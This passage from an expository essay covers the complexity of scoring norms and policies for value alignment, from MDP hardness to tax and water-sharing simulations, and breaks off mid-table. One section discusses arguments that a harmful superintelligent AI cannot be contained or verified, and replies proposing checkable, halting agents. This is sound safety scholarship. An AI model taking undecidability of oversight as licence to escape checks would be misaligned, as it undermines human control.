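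Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk also consider plans with loops, which can go on indefinitely. Scoring these plans in a propositional description is PSPACE-complete, and the proof involves no randomness. In the proof, the facts record a computer's memory, and the plan repeats a single action that carries out the next step of a computation each time. The plan reaches the goal state if the computation accepts its input.

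Such a town has only one trajectory, but it is still hard to score because that trajectory may pass through as many as 2ⁿ states before it reaches the goal or starts to repeat. In general, nobody knows a faster way to find out where it leads than to follow it.

These theorems are about the probability of reaching a goal, while a council may care about discounted welfare. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk connect the two with an idea that they credit to Anne Condon. Suppose the town's history stops at the end of each year with probability 0.1. When it stops, it counts as a success with probability equal to that year's welfare and as a failure otherwise. The probability of success is then a tenth of the expected discounted welfare, so it is 0.722 for the town with the solvent treasury. (The formula printed in their paper leaves out the failures. Without them, a town whose welfare was always 0.5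 would be certain to succeed eventually.)

They warn in a footnote that for propositional descriptions the equivalence may require a discount factor exponentially close to 1. This limits how far the PSPACE result applies to an ordinary council. With a factor of 0.9, the thousandth year has a weight of about 10⁻⁴⁶, so events in year 2³⁰⁰ hardly affect the score. The result applies more directly to aims without a deadline, such as never letting the treasury go bankrupt.

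Their tables also cover the search for a plan or policy that beats the threshold:

| Question | Flat description | Propositional description |
|---|---|---|
| Does this plan without loops beat the threshold? | in P | PP-complete |
| Does this plan with loops beat it? | in P | PSPACE-complete |
| Does any small plan without loops beat it? | NP-complete | NP^PP-complete |
| Does any policy beat it, whatever its size? | P-complete | EXP-complete |

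NP^PP is the class of problems that a computer could solve by guessing an answer, here a plan, and then checking it with a PP computation. EXP contains every problem solvable in exponential time, and it is the only class in the table known to be larger than P. The problem in the bottom right entry is therefore intractable without any unproved assumption. No efficient algorithm can decide, for every town described by facts, whether some policy beats a given threshold over an unlimited horizon. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* (2000) reports a similar result for finite horizons, where provably no polynomial-time algorithm can find the best policy if the description is very succinct.

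Requiring a small plan makes the search harder in the flat column and easier in the propositional one. In the flat case, a small plan has to take the same action in many different states, which is hard to arrange without losing quality. In the propositional case, a town may have 2³⁰⁰ states, and an unrestricted plan may be too long to write down, so searching only small plans saves work.

### A blind council with no last year

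An algorithm can solve each of these problems, even if some would take longer than the age of the universe. Other planning problems are *undecidable*, which means that no algorithm can answer every instance correctly in a finite time. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) shows that it is undecidable whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold, when the horizon is infinite or has no fixed end and the planner has only probabilistic information about the state.

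The problem is undecidable only if the council cannot see the whole state and has no fixed last year. A council that sees the whole state can find its best policy in polynomial time from a flat description, even over an infinite horizon. One with a fixed last year can in principle try every plan. A council with neither can still score any finite plan it writes down, but there is no general rule for how long a plan it must consider before it can stop searching.

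Madani, Hanks and Condon extend the result to discounted rewards, where allowing a small error makes the problem finite. If welfare lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, everything after the 66th year adds less than 0.01 to the score, so a council that accepts an error of 0.01 can ignore those years. The finite problem may still be far too large to solve.

### When the agent is an arbitrary program

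So far the policy has been a table of actions or a small plan. But an AI agent is a program, and a program can do anything a computer can do. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that if some programs have a property of behavior and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. A program's behavior here means which outputs it gives for which inputs.

The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program T and input I, whether T ever stops when run on I. Suppose there were a perfect checker that could tell whether any given agent would ever confiscate everybody's property. For any T and I, one could write an agent that first runs T on I and confiscates everything as soon as T stops. Applying the checker to this agent would then show whether T stops, which no algorithm can do for every T and I, so the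 checker can't exist. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the general proof, which works the same way for every property that Rice's theorem covers.

Even a short program can be hard to assess. An agent might leave the tax rate at 20 per cent while it searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and confiscate everything if it finds one. Proving this agent harmless would mean proving Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unproven since 1742.

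In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply this argument to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human, which they assume can run any program and takes the state of the world as its input. Containing it would require blocking its actions when they would harm people and allowing them otherwise. To do this, one would have to decide whether a given program with a given input will cause harm. They prove that this problem is undecidable, using a program that runs an arbitrary computation and then harms humans. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* draws a related conclusion from the theorems of Gödel and Turing, that any sufficiently expressive formal AI system will behave in undecidable ways.

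The mathematics is sound, but it concerns a checker that must work for every program. In the 2016 preprint of their paper, Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", tiny machines that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. At that time, nobody had settled whether about 40 machines with five states run for ever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the five-state machines with a computer-checked proof. The general problem remains undecidable, but people can solve particular cases, sometimes after decades of work.

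### Agents built to be checkable

A government doesn't have to accept an arbitrary program. The rule "30 per cent when the treasury is nearly empty, 20 per cent otherwise" is a program too, and anybody can see which rates it will set. In a broadly similar reply to Alfonseca and colleagues, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge argues that the impossibility result does not rule out practical work on making future AI systems safe.

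Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this. They acknowledge that engineers prove programs correct in fields such as train scheduling, but think the restrictions this requires would make an AI useless against epidemics, poverty or climate change. This is a claim about which programs are useful, and computability theory does little to settle it. They support it by noting that such machines would be written in general-purpose programming languages, but people write simple, checkable programs in those languages every day. Their point that such a machine would take the state of the world as its input is stronger, because that makes the number of cases enormous even for a simple program.

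In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that the alignment of an arbitrary program is undecidable and propose restricting how agents are built. They assume that a judge already exists, meaning a function that approves or rejects any pair of input and output. A designer could start from components known to satisfy the judge and combine them only in ways that preserve this, or could ensure that the agent always halts. An ordinary neural network always halts because it performs a fixed number of operations on each input. If the input has L bits, a checker can run the network on all 2^L possible inputs and apply the judge to each input-output pair.

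Putting a language model in a loop to make an agent removes this guarantee, because the loop may never end. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces it to stop after a fixed number of steps. They also claim that once halting is decidable, so are the agent's other properties, but this holds only if the number of possible inputs is finite. For example, an agent could read a number k, run some program T for k steps, and confiscate everything only if T has finished by then. This agent halts on every input, but deciding whether it ever confiscates anything requires deciding whether T halts, which is the halting problem. A step counter can also make the number of possible inputs finite by limiting how much the agent can read.

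The remaining task is finite but may be too large to complete. An agent that reads the town's 300 facts has 2³⁰⁰ possible inputs. Melo and colleagues concede that decidable doesn't mean tractable, and they give 2⁸⁰ steps as an example of tractable. At a billion checks a second, one machine would need about 38 million years for that many steps, which would cover only a town with 80 facts. Their judge also evaluates single outputs. A tax rate can be unobjectionable in itself and still ruin the town ten years later, so a judge of trajectories would have to work out the consequences of each decision, which is the original scoring problem.

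### The cost of agreeing on a score

People may disagree with an agent about a score even if the agent can compute it. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asks how many messages they would need to exchange to agree. The simplest version has one human, one AI system and one function that gives each state a number from 0 to 1. The human and the AI system begin with different beliefs about how likely each state is, and their expected values for the function must end up within ε of each other with probability above 1 − δ.

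Nayebi proves that on the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages are enough, where D is the number of states. With 300 facts, the first term is 2³⁰⁰. This is an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that so many messages are necessary, although Nayebi also derives a lower limit showing that nothing can speed up agreement when the number of tasks or agents grows exponentially. Unlike the figures above, the upper limit counts messages between perfectly rational parties with unlimited computing power, who could score any policy immediately.

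The number of messages depends heavily on whether the parties start with different beliefs. Nayebi cites an earlier result by Scott Aaronson that two parties who start from the same probabilities need only about 1/(δε²) messages, however many states there are. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 2,000 messages, up to a constant factor. In the town, starting from the same probabilities would mean that the residents and the agent trust the same world model before they argue about the score. Nayebi considers this unlikely even between two humans.

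### Estimates within a fixed error

The hardness theorems show that, given the usual assumptions, no algorithm is fast for every town. An algorithm could still be fast for many towns, such as the one in which facts change independently. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk mention early experiments in which random PP problems behaved much like random NP problems, and they hope that methods that work well on NP problems could also work on PP problems.

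The theorems about scoring also concern exact thresholds. In the town built from a formula with 300 variables, simulating one year takes 300 coin tosses and a check of each clause. By Hoeffding's inequality, 18,445 simulated years are enough to estimate the probability that the residents are content to within 0.01, with at least 95 per cent confidence. But sampling can't answer MAJSAT itself when that probability is very close to one half. To tell a probability of exactly one half from one that is larger by 2⁻³⁰⁰, the same inequality would require more than 10¹⁸⁰ samples.

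Discounted welfare over many years is hardly more difficult to estimate. If yearly welfare lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, scores range from 0 to 10. With 18,445 rollouts of 66 years each, a council gets an estimate within about 0.11 of the true score, again with 95 per cent confidence. A laptop could simulate these roughly 1.2 million years quickly. The linear equations would give the score from each of the 2³⁰⁰ possible starting states, but the council only needs the score from the town's current state.

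Sampling works here because each rollout is short. It fails for the town that imitates a computer, where a single rollout could take 2ⁿ steps. The probability of reaching the goal in that town is either 0 or 1, so an estimate within 0.4 of the true value is enough to tell which. Approximating the score is therefore as hard as computing it exactly. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk were also cautious about using simulation to search for good policies, because nobody had shown that approximation makes the worst case of that search easier.

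Sampling also cannot settle whether ruin is possible. If only one of the 2³⁰⁰ assignments leads to ruin, the sampled runs will almost certainly miss it. Finding out whether such an assignment exists is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete.

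## Simulated outcomes in a society of 200 taxpayers

Sampling can estimate one policy's score well even when there are too many states to list. Using samples to choose among thousands of policies is harder, because chance affects every measured score and the highest scores tend to be the ones that chance raised most. Montes and Sierra faced this problem in their 2021 and 2022 papers, where they simulated a small society and searched for the tax rules that best promote equality and fairness.

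### Ten evaders and twelve parameters

The society has 200 residents, and ten of them are tax evaders. The program first gives each resident a random wealth between 0 and 100. At every step it ranks the residents by wealth and splits them into five groups of 40. Four norms then determine who pays and who receives.

The collection norm sets a tax rate on wealth for each group. Evaders always try to avoid paying. The detection norm sets the probability of catching each evader, at most one half per step, and the fine norm sets what a caught evader pays on top of the evaded tax. All the money goes into a common fund, which grows by 5 per cent. The redistribution norm gives each group a share of the fund, which its members, including evaders, split equally. The norms have twelve parameters (five tax rates, five shares, one probability and one fine), but only eleven can vary freely because the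 shares must add up to 100 per cent.

Wealth can be any non-negative number, so there are infinitely many states and nobody can list all the paths. Even from a fixed starting state, ten steps give about 1.3 × 10³⁰ paths, far too many to list, because the authorities may catch any combination of the ten evaders at each step, which gives 1,024 possible outcomes per step. The backward procedure used for the prisoner's dilemma doesn't help here, because two paths rarely leave all 200 residents with exactly the same wealth.

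### Scoring the last state

Montes and Sierra therefore estimate alignment by simulation, and they also change its definition. The alignment of a set of norms N with a value v becomes

$$\mathrm{Algn}_{N,v}=\mathbb{E}\left[f_v(\mathrm{out}(P_N))\right]$$

where P with index N is a random path under the norms, "out" picks its last state, and f is the state score for the value. To estimate this, the program simulates 500 paths of ten steps each and averages the scores of their last states. Because the formula is an expectation, probable paths count for more, which fixes the equal weighting of paths in the older definition. But it ignores everything before the last step, so ten steps of misery followed by a recovery would score as well as steady comfort if they ended in the same state.

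The older definition started from each person's own preferences. In the tax society, the score instead represents the view of an outside examiner, such as a tax authority, who can see everyone's wealth. Montes and Sierra consider this a bigger departure from the older definition than scoring only the last state.

The score for equality is 1 − 2G, where G is the Gini index:

$$G=\frac{\sum_{i,j}|x_i-x_j|}{2n^{2}\bar{x}}$$

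Here n is the number of residents, x with an index is one resident's wealth, and x with a bar is the average wealth. G is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and close to 1 when one person has everything. With wealth spread uniformly between 0 and 100, G is about a third, so the society starts with an equality score of about 0.34.

The fairness score is 2p − 1, where p is the share of evaders who are in the poorest group. At the start, one evader in five is in that group by chance, so the score is −0.6. This is a narrow measure of fairness because it leaves out honest residents.

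Montes and Sierra combine the two values by multiplying their scores, and they make the product negative if both scores are negative. They call this combination demanding because it is high only when both scores are high. But raising equality can also lower the combined score, which they don't discuss. For example, if fairness is stuck at −0.28, raising equality from 0.5 to 0.95 lowers the combined score from −0.14 to −0.27. A search that maximises this score would therefore select less equality whenever it can't make fairness positive.

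### The tax codes that the search found

A genetic algorithm searches for the best values of the twelve parameters. It begins with 100 random tax codes and scores each one by simulation. To choose each parent, it draws two codes at random and keeps the better one. It then mixes the parameter values of two parents to produce new codes. The five best codes of each round replace the five worst new ones. The search stops when a code scores above 0.9, after 50 rounds without improvement, or after 500 rounds in total.

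The results, in per cent and from the poorest group to the richest, are as follows:

| Target | Tax rates | Shares of the fund | Detection | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 44 | 61 |
| Fairness | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 45 | 56 |
| Combination | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 | 31 | 77 |
| Lower of the two scores | 4, 60, 74, 33, 58 | 3, 37, 35, 16, 9 | 45 | 85 |

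The last row comes from a search for the code under which equality and fairness are most *compatible*. Montes and Sierra call values compatible to degree d under a set of norms if the norms score at least d on each value, so the search maximised the lower of the two scores.

| Code optimised for | Equality score | Fairness score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | −0.26 |
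| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Combination | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Lower of the two scores | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

The equality code taxes everyone at a roughly similar rate and pays most groups similar amounts. It lowers the Gini index to 0.025, but most evaders end up as the richest people in the society. The fairness code barely taxes the poorest group and gives it almost nothing, so evaders who fall into it stay there. It takes most of the wealth of the two richest groups, where undetected evaders collect, and gives the largest share to the middle. On average, more than nine of the ten evaders end up in the poorest group, but the code also impoverishes many honest residents. Its fine is lower than the equality code's, and its detection rate is only one percentage point higher.

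Pursuing equality therefore hurt fairness, even though pursuing fairness helped equality. The search for compatibility reached 0.74, slightly above the combination code's 0.71, and Montes and Sierra concede that one could see this as little improvement.

The first two codes may not be the best available, although Montes and Sierra call them optimal. The search was set to stop at the first code above 0.9, so a longer search might have found a better one.

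### Credit for single norms

Montes and Sierra measure each norm's contribution using the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. They start from a baseline with no taxes, equal shares, no detection and no fines, under which nobody's wealth changes. They then introduce the four norms one at a time. A norm's Shapley value is the change in the score when that norm is added, averaged over all 24 possible orders.

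| Target | Collection | Redistribution | Detection | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Fairness | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Combination | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

Under the equality code, paying out the fund seems to reduce inequality much more than collecting the taxes does. The average starting wealth in the five groups is about 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and the Gini index of these five numbers is 0.320. If everyone pays, collecting the taxes lowers it only to 0.315, and paying out the fund then lowers it to 0.208. Montes and Sierra conclude instead that the gap in wealth shrinks when the state collects the taxes, and their 2021 paper adds that the Gini index mostly falls before the money is paid back, which seems to be wrong.

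The redistribution norm has a low Shapley value because of the baseline. Removing the norm replaces the code's shares with equal ones, which are nearly the same, and the payments continue. The Shapley value therefore measures the benefit of paying shares of 20, 22, 19, 26 and 13 per cent instead of five shares of 20 per cent.

The zero for collection in the last row does not by itself show that collection has no effect, because a norm can raise the score when added in some orders, lower it in others, and still average zero. Montes and Sierra found that adding a norm never lowers the score under the equality code, so a zero there does mean the norm has no effect. Under the other two codes, adding a norm sometimes lowers the score, so a zero could be an average of gains and losses.

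Four norms have 16 subsets, so the program needs to score only 16 tax codes to compute these figures. With 30 norms, it would need to score more than a billion.

### The luckiest of 50,000 candidates

A search of up to 500 rounds, with 100 tax codes in each, can score about 50,000 codes. A code can come first because it is good or because its 500 simulated paths happened to turn out well, so the winner's measured score is too high on average. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that researchers have given this effect several names, including the *winner's curse* and, in a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler, the *optimizer's curse*.

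The size of the bias depends on how much the candidates really differ. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which is about choosing among proposed changes to an AI system, gives a formula for it. If the candidates' errors are independent, the best-measured of K candidates is overstated on average by

$$(1-h^{2})\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from true differences, and κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. For the 100 codes in one round, κ is about 2.5.

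Suppose that 500 paths give a fairness score with a standard error of 0.005, which is about right for a good code if the evaders' outcomes are independent. In an early round, the codes differ widely, perhaps with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the winner's score is overstated by only 0.0003. Late in the search, when the codes may be so similar that their differences are smaller than the noise, this bias, known as the winner's curse, rises to about 0.013.

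Stopping at a threshold can make this worse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* considers a harmful change whose true effect is −e, measured with a standard error of e. The change looks like an improvement about one time in six. In those cases, its measured effect is too high by 1.53e on average, so it appears to bring a gain of about half of e.

Keeping the five best codes can also preserve a lucky score. Montes and Sierra write that this step guarantees the best code's alignment never falls from one round to the next. If the program keeps the old measurements, the guarantee applies only to the measured score, and the true score can still fall. A code with a lucky score then stays on top until another code beats that score.

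Montes and Sierra give no error bars, but two checks on their numbers suggest that the combination code's score of 0.66 is too high. Shapley values must add up to the difference between the code's score and the baseline's. They do for equality and fairness, but for the combination they add up to 0.83, which together with the baseline of −0.22 gives a score of 0.61. The paper reports the sum as 0.88, and rounding could explain only about 0.02 of the difference, though a misprint could also be the cause. The code's separate scores of 0.71 and 0.88 also have a product of only 0.62, although the average of a product can exceed the product of the averages if equality and fairness rise together. Still, the search for the combination never reached 0.9, so it ran until it stalled or used up its rounds, which gave it many chances to pick a score that was high by luck.

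The usual remedy is to score the winner again on fresh paths. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomised experiments, separates choosing the best option from estimating how good it is. If the council only wants the best code, an inflated score does no harm as long as the right code comes first. The council needs to rescore the winner if it will adopt a code only when the true score is above 0.9.

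Fresh paths also don't correct errors in the model. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) argues that, for predictive models in general, evaluating the chosen policy on new data with the same biased model leaves the bias in place. In the tax society, money in the common fund grows by 5 per cent at every step and untaxed money doesn't grow at all, so higher taxes always make the society richer. Nobody works less or starts to hide income when the rate reaches 79 per cent. Simulating another million paths would confirm the score of a code with that rate, but wouldn't make the score any more realistic. Montes and Sierra do say that the example isn't meant to reflect actual tax policy.

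### A bound that holds for every candidate

Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of one estimate to 0.12 with 95 per cent probability, given 500 paths and scores between −1 and 1. But if each of 1,000 estimates has a 5 per cent chance of a larger error, 50 would be expected to have one, and the search tends to select those that are too high.

The *union bound* deals with this. The probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. For K candidates with n paths each, and scores in a range of width R, the probability that any estimate is off by ε or more is therefore at most

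$$2K\exp\left(-\frac{2n\varepsilon^{2}}{R^{2}}\right)$$

Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for ε gives

$$\varepsilon=R\sqrt{\frac{\ln(40K)}{2n}}$$

For 1,000 candidates, R = 2 and n = 500, ln(40,000) is about 10.6, so ε is 2 × √(10.6/1,000), or about 0.21. All 1,000 estimates are then within 0.21 of their true values with at least 95 per cent probability.

| Candidates | Error with 500 paths each | Paths each for an error of 0.05 |
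|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 2,952 |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 8,478 |
| 50,000 | 0.24 | 11,607 |
| 2.5 × 10²⁰ | 0.45 | about 40,500 |

The last row covers every tax code whose parameters are whole percentages, as in Montes and Sierra's printed results. Covering all of these codes instead of one takes only about fourteen times as many paths per code, because the number of paths needed for each code grows logarithmically with the number of codes. But each code would still have to be simulated, which would take about 10²⁵ paths in total. Most of the computation therefore comes from the number of codes, and much less comes from the extra precision each estimate needs.

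If every estimate is within ε of the true score, the winner's true score is at most 2ε below that of the best candidate tried. In the worst case, the winner's estimate is too high by ε and the best candidate's is too low by ε. With 1,000 candidates and 500 paths each, the gap could be as large as 0.41, which is too wide to be of much use. With 8,478 paths each, the gap is at most 0.1. The bound still holds if the search uses earlier results to pick later candidates, as long as it simulates fresh random paths for each candidate.

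These errors are pessimistic because Hoeffding's inequality allows for scores that jump between −1 and 1. If the standard error is 0.005, the top score among 1,000 equally good codes would be too high by only about 0.016 on average. This smaller figure depends on assumptions about the noise, whereas Hoeffding's bound is guaranteed without any knowledge of it.

Neither figure covers the codes that the search never tried. Even 50,000 codes are only about one in 5 × 10¹⁵ of the possible codes with whole-percentage rates. Montes and Sierra acknowledge in their 2021 paper that a few norms can create a search space too large to explore, and in 2022 they leave to future work the question of how the amount of computation grows with the size of the society. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) studies a different kind of norm, conditional rules with deadlines, and proves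 that deriving them from records of agents' behaviour is NP-complete.

### Choosing norms without simulating a society

Scoring each norm in advance avoids the need for trajectories. In *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018) assume that a regulator already has a list of candidate norms and a *norm promotion function*, which gives the degree to which each norm promotes or demotes each value, on a scale from −1 to 1. A norm's total is the sum of its numbers, weighted by how much society prefers each value, and the score of a set of norms is the sum of their totals.

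The difficulty arises because some norms contradict each other and others are redundant because a more general norm already covers them. Serramia and colleagues prove that finding the best consistent set of norms is NP-hard, even without considering moral values. If each norm is a point and a line joins each contradictory pair, then choosing as many compatible norms as possible is the *maximum independent set* problem, which is NP-hard.

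A linear program represents the choice of norms, with a variable for each norm that is 1 if the regulator adopts it and 0 if not. A constraint such as x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 prevents the regulator from adopting two contradictory norms together. The tests ran a commercial solver on randomly generated problems, using an ordinary desktop computer. In 27,000 runs without moral values, the hardest type of problem took 1.6 seconds on average with 500 norms, 7 seconds with 1,000 and 280 seconds with 5,000. Problems were harder with many contradictions and few general norms that covered others.

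Adding moral values made little difference to the solving time. For 5,000 norms, the median was 199 seconds without values and between 191 and 227 seconds with them, depending on how the values were distributed. These times are impressive for an NP-hard problem with about 10¹⁵⁰⁵ possible selections of norms. However, the tests used only random instances, so other problems of this size may be harder.

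The small example in the same paper shows how much the best choice depends on the scores. At an airport border, free crossing fully promotes free movement and fully demotes safety, while making passengers fill in a form does the reverse. If free movement has a weight of 2 and safety a weight of 1, free crossing scores 2 − 1 = 1, and requiring a form from local passengers scores −2 + 1 = −1. By this formula, the best choice is free crossing alone. Yet the paper gives the best choice as free crossing plus a form for either locals or visitors, which scores 0 in total. That answer would be right if only promotion counted.

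Montes and Sierra object that Serramia and colleagues feed the support for each value into the algorithm "without further justification". They argue that whether a norm supports a value has to be judged by the outcomes it brings about. Their tax model supports them on one point, which is that a norm's contribution can depend on the other norms in force. For example, a fine changes nothing if the probability of detection is zero, because only evaders who are caught pay it. A linear program that adds up fixed scores leaves out such interactions, apart from the contradictions and redundancies that the regulator lists by hand.

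### Where the scores could come from

*Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, published in 2023 by Serramia and a partly different group, tries to fill the same gap, though it doesn't discuss this objection. It derives a norm's scores from moral judgements of the action that the norm regulates. For each value, two numbers from −1 to 1 measure how praiseworthy it is to perform the action and how praiseworthy it is not to. An obligation promotes the value by half the difference between the two numbers. A prohibition has the opposite score, and the regulator chooses what fraction of the obligation's score a permission gets.

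For example, picking up litter that blocks one's way is judged 0.8 for civility and leaving it is judged 0, so an obligation to pick it up promotes civility by 0.4. Picking it up takes time, so it is judged −0.5 for timeliness and leaving it 0.5, which means the obligation demotes timeliness by 0.5. If civility counts twice as much as timeliness, the total is 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3.

The paper also takes judgements from the 2017 European Values Study to consider whether Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic should permit or prohibit divorce and adoption by homosexual couples. It weights two values, religion by the share of respondents who consider religion important and permissiveness by the share who don't. Each group's answers to questions about homosexual parents and divorce supply the judgements. For adoption in Sweden, permission scores 0.31 × 0.44 + 0.69 × 0.61 = 0.56. The method recommends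 permitting both in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibiting both in Albania.

In the Czech case, permission to adopt has a score of only 0.07. If the non-religious respondents' average judgement had been 0.02 instead of 0.12, the score would have been slightly negative and the method would have recommended a ban. The paper gives no margin of error for these scores.

This only partly answers Montes and Sierra. Others can now check where the scores come from, but the scores measure what people think of an action, and the method leaves out what happens to families under either rule. Most people can approve of a norm whose results they would dislike. Simulation requires judgement too, since Montes and Sierra had to decide that fairness means having evaders in the poorest group. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* lists further limitations, including that the method assumes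 a known set of values and a ready list of candidate norms.

### When values change as well

Both approaches treat people's values as fixed while searching for suitable norms. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*. They consider systems in which people and organisations act through software agents. They call it *value-norm equilibrium* when the members' values align with the system's norms. The equilibrium may not last, because members join and leave, and their values can change in response to the norms. An organisation can restore it by revising its norms, or members can reconsider their values.

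Ajmeri and colleagues present a research agenda with six open challenges and no experiments. One is to find measures of alignment. They write that existing measures for norms focus on how often people comply and what enforcement costs, and don't distinguish people who agree with a norm from people who fear the penalty. They also want to know how far norms and values can diverge before people abandon a norm in large numbers, and how quickly norms can change without destabilising the system.

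If residents' values could change in the tax society, evaders might start paying and honest residents might stop as their views of the tax's fairness changed. Each state would then have to include residents' values as well as their wealth. The program could still sample paths, but it would need a model of how taxes affect residents' values, and someone would have to decide whether to score the last state by residents' initial or final values.

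## Judging a whole path when water is shared in a drought

Holgado-Sánchez, Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithms for learning value-aligned policies considering admissibility relaxation*, score the whole path of water distribution in a drought. As they read the legal requirements, equity has to hold at all times. Scoring only the last state, as Montes and Sierra do in their tax society, would overlook a village that had no water in July if the distribution was fair again by September.

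### One tanker and four villages

A tanker truck that holds 60,000 litres carries water from a reservoir to four villages with 25, 260, 1,000 and 1,050 residents. Each step takes about an hour. In a step, the truck either drives to a neighbouring village and unloads some water, or returns to the reservoir and fills up. It may return only when it is empty. Residents use more water when they have more. In the smallest village, each person uses 4 litres an hour when water is scarce. When the village has more than 350 litres per person, irrigation raises this to 100 litres an hour.

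A state consists of the litres per resident in each village, the truck's position and its load. Its score for equity is 1 − G, where G is the Gini index of the water available to each of the 2,335 residents. For a path P through the states s₀ to sₙ, the alignment with a value v is

$$\mathrm{agg}_v(P)=\mathrm{agg}\left(\{f_v(s_0),\dots,f_v(s_n)\}\right)$$

where f is the state score and agg is a rule for combining scores. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues choose the average, because the deliveries have no fixed end and an average does not depend on the length of the path.

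A good average can conceal a few terrible hours, so they also restrict which paths are *admissible*. Under *local* behaviour, the agent always moves to the state with the highest equity among those it can reach in one step. Under *ε-local* behaviour, the next state t only has to satisfy

$$f_v(t)\geq\max_{t'}f_v(t')-\varepsilon$$

where t′ runs over all the states within one step. Under *τ-constrained* behaviour, every state on the path must score at least τ.

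The local policy is easy to justify under the law, but it is short-sighted because it accounts for only the next hour. The smallest delivery, 15,000 litres, would give each of the 25 people in the smallest village 600 litres. This would make the distribution less equal at first, although these residents would be down to 300 litres each after three hours. In the test, the truck never visited them.

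### Learning to look further ahead

Searching through all sequences of deliveries is often infeasible, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its policy by trial and error in a simulation. The program keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of how good each action a is in each state s. After every step, it corrects the estimate by a fraction of

$$\delta=r-\hat r+Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

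Here r is the equity of the new state s′, r̂ is a running estimate of average equity, and a′ is the best admissible action in s′. An action's estimate rises if it leads to above-average equity, either at once or later. (The full version uses two such tables to reduce a bias in the estimates.)

The algorithm ε-ADQL learns a policy that takes only ε-local actions. Its extension, ε-CADQL, also subtracts a penalty λ from r whenever a state scores below τ. The penalty starts at 0 and grows with the number of violations, up to the average equity divided by the share of steps with a violation.

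This doesn't guarantee that paths without violations are preferred whatever their equity, though Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues write that it does. If average equity is 0.82 and 5.6 per cent of steps are violations, λ can be at most about 14.6. With λ at that maximum, a path with average equity of 0.92 and violations in 1 per cent of its steps scores 0.92 − 0.146, or about 0.77, which beats a path that averages 0.72 without any violations. On an endless path, one hour below the threshold doesn't change the average. The score therefore penalizes how often equity falls below the threshold instead of requiring that it never does.

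Both algorithms trained for 30,000 rounds with ε at 0.1 and τ at 0.7, and were then compared with the local policy on a test in which the truck delivers 3 million litres. The local policy averaged 0.71 and fell below 0.7 many times. ε-ADQL averaged 0.842 and fell below 0.7 once, while ε-CADQL averaged 0.812 and never fell below it.

The results are less clear over 1,000 random starting states. Both algorithms averaged about 0.82, with violations in about 5.6 per cent of steps, though some of the starting states were probably already below 0.7. A policy trained without the ε-local restriction, but held to it in the test, averaged 0.86, with violations in 3.65 per cent of steps. When the researchers tightened ε to 0.01 without retraining, that policy and ε-ADQL fell below 0.81 and violated the threshold in at least 18 per cent of steps. Under the same change, ε-CADQL still averaged 0.84, with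 violations in 3.56 per cent of steps.

Even a policy that never fell below the threshold could leave people without water. The Gini index compares shares, so the score is a perfect 1 even if everyone has only one litre. If some residents have nothing and the rest have equal amounts, G is the fraction who have nothing. With both of the smaller villages dry, that fraction is 285 of 2,335, and the state still scores 0.88. The test starts with no water in the smallest village, and that state scores 0.94. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues want to exclude allocations that leave people without enough water for basic needs, but that would require a threshold on litres in the worst-off village.

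### Two policies and four verdicts

Averaging is only one way to combine scores. Suppose a council is planning for a four-month drought. It can keep all its tankers delivering water, or divert some for two months to help lay a pipe. For simplicity, each policy has one possible trajectory, and everyone agrees on the equity score of every state.

| Policy | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
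| Tankers | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Pipe | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

| Way of combining the scores | Tankers | Pipe | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last state | 0.6 | 0.9 | pipe |
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.625 | pipe |
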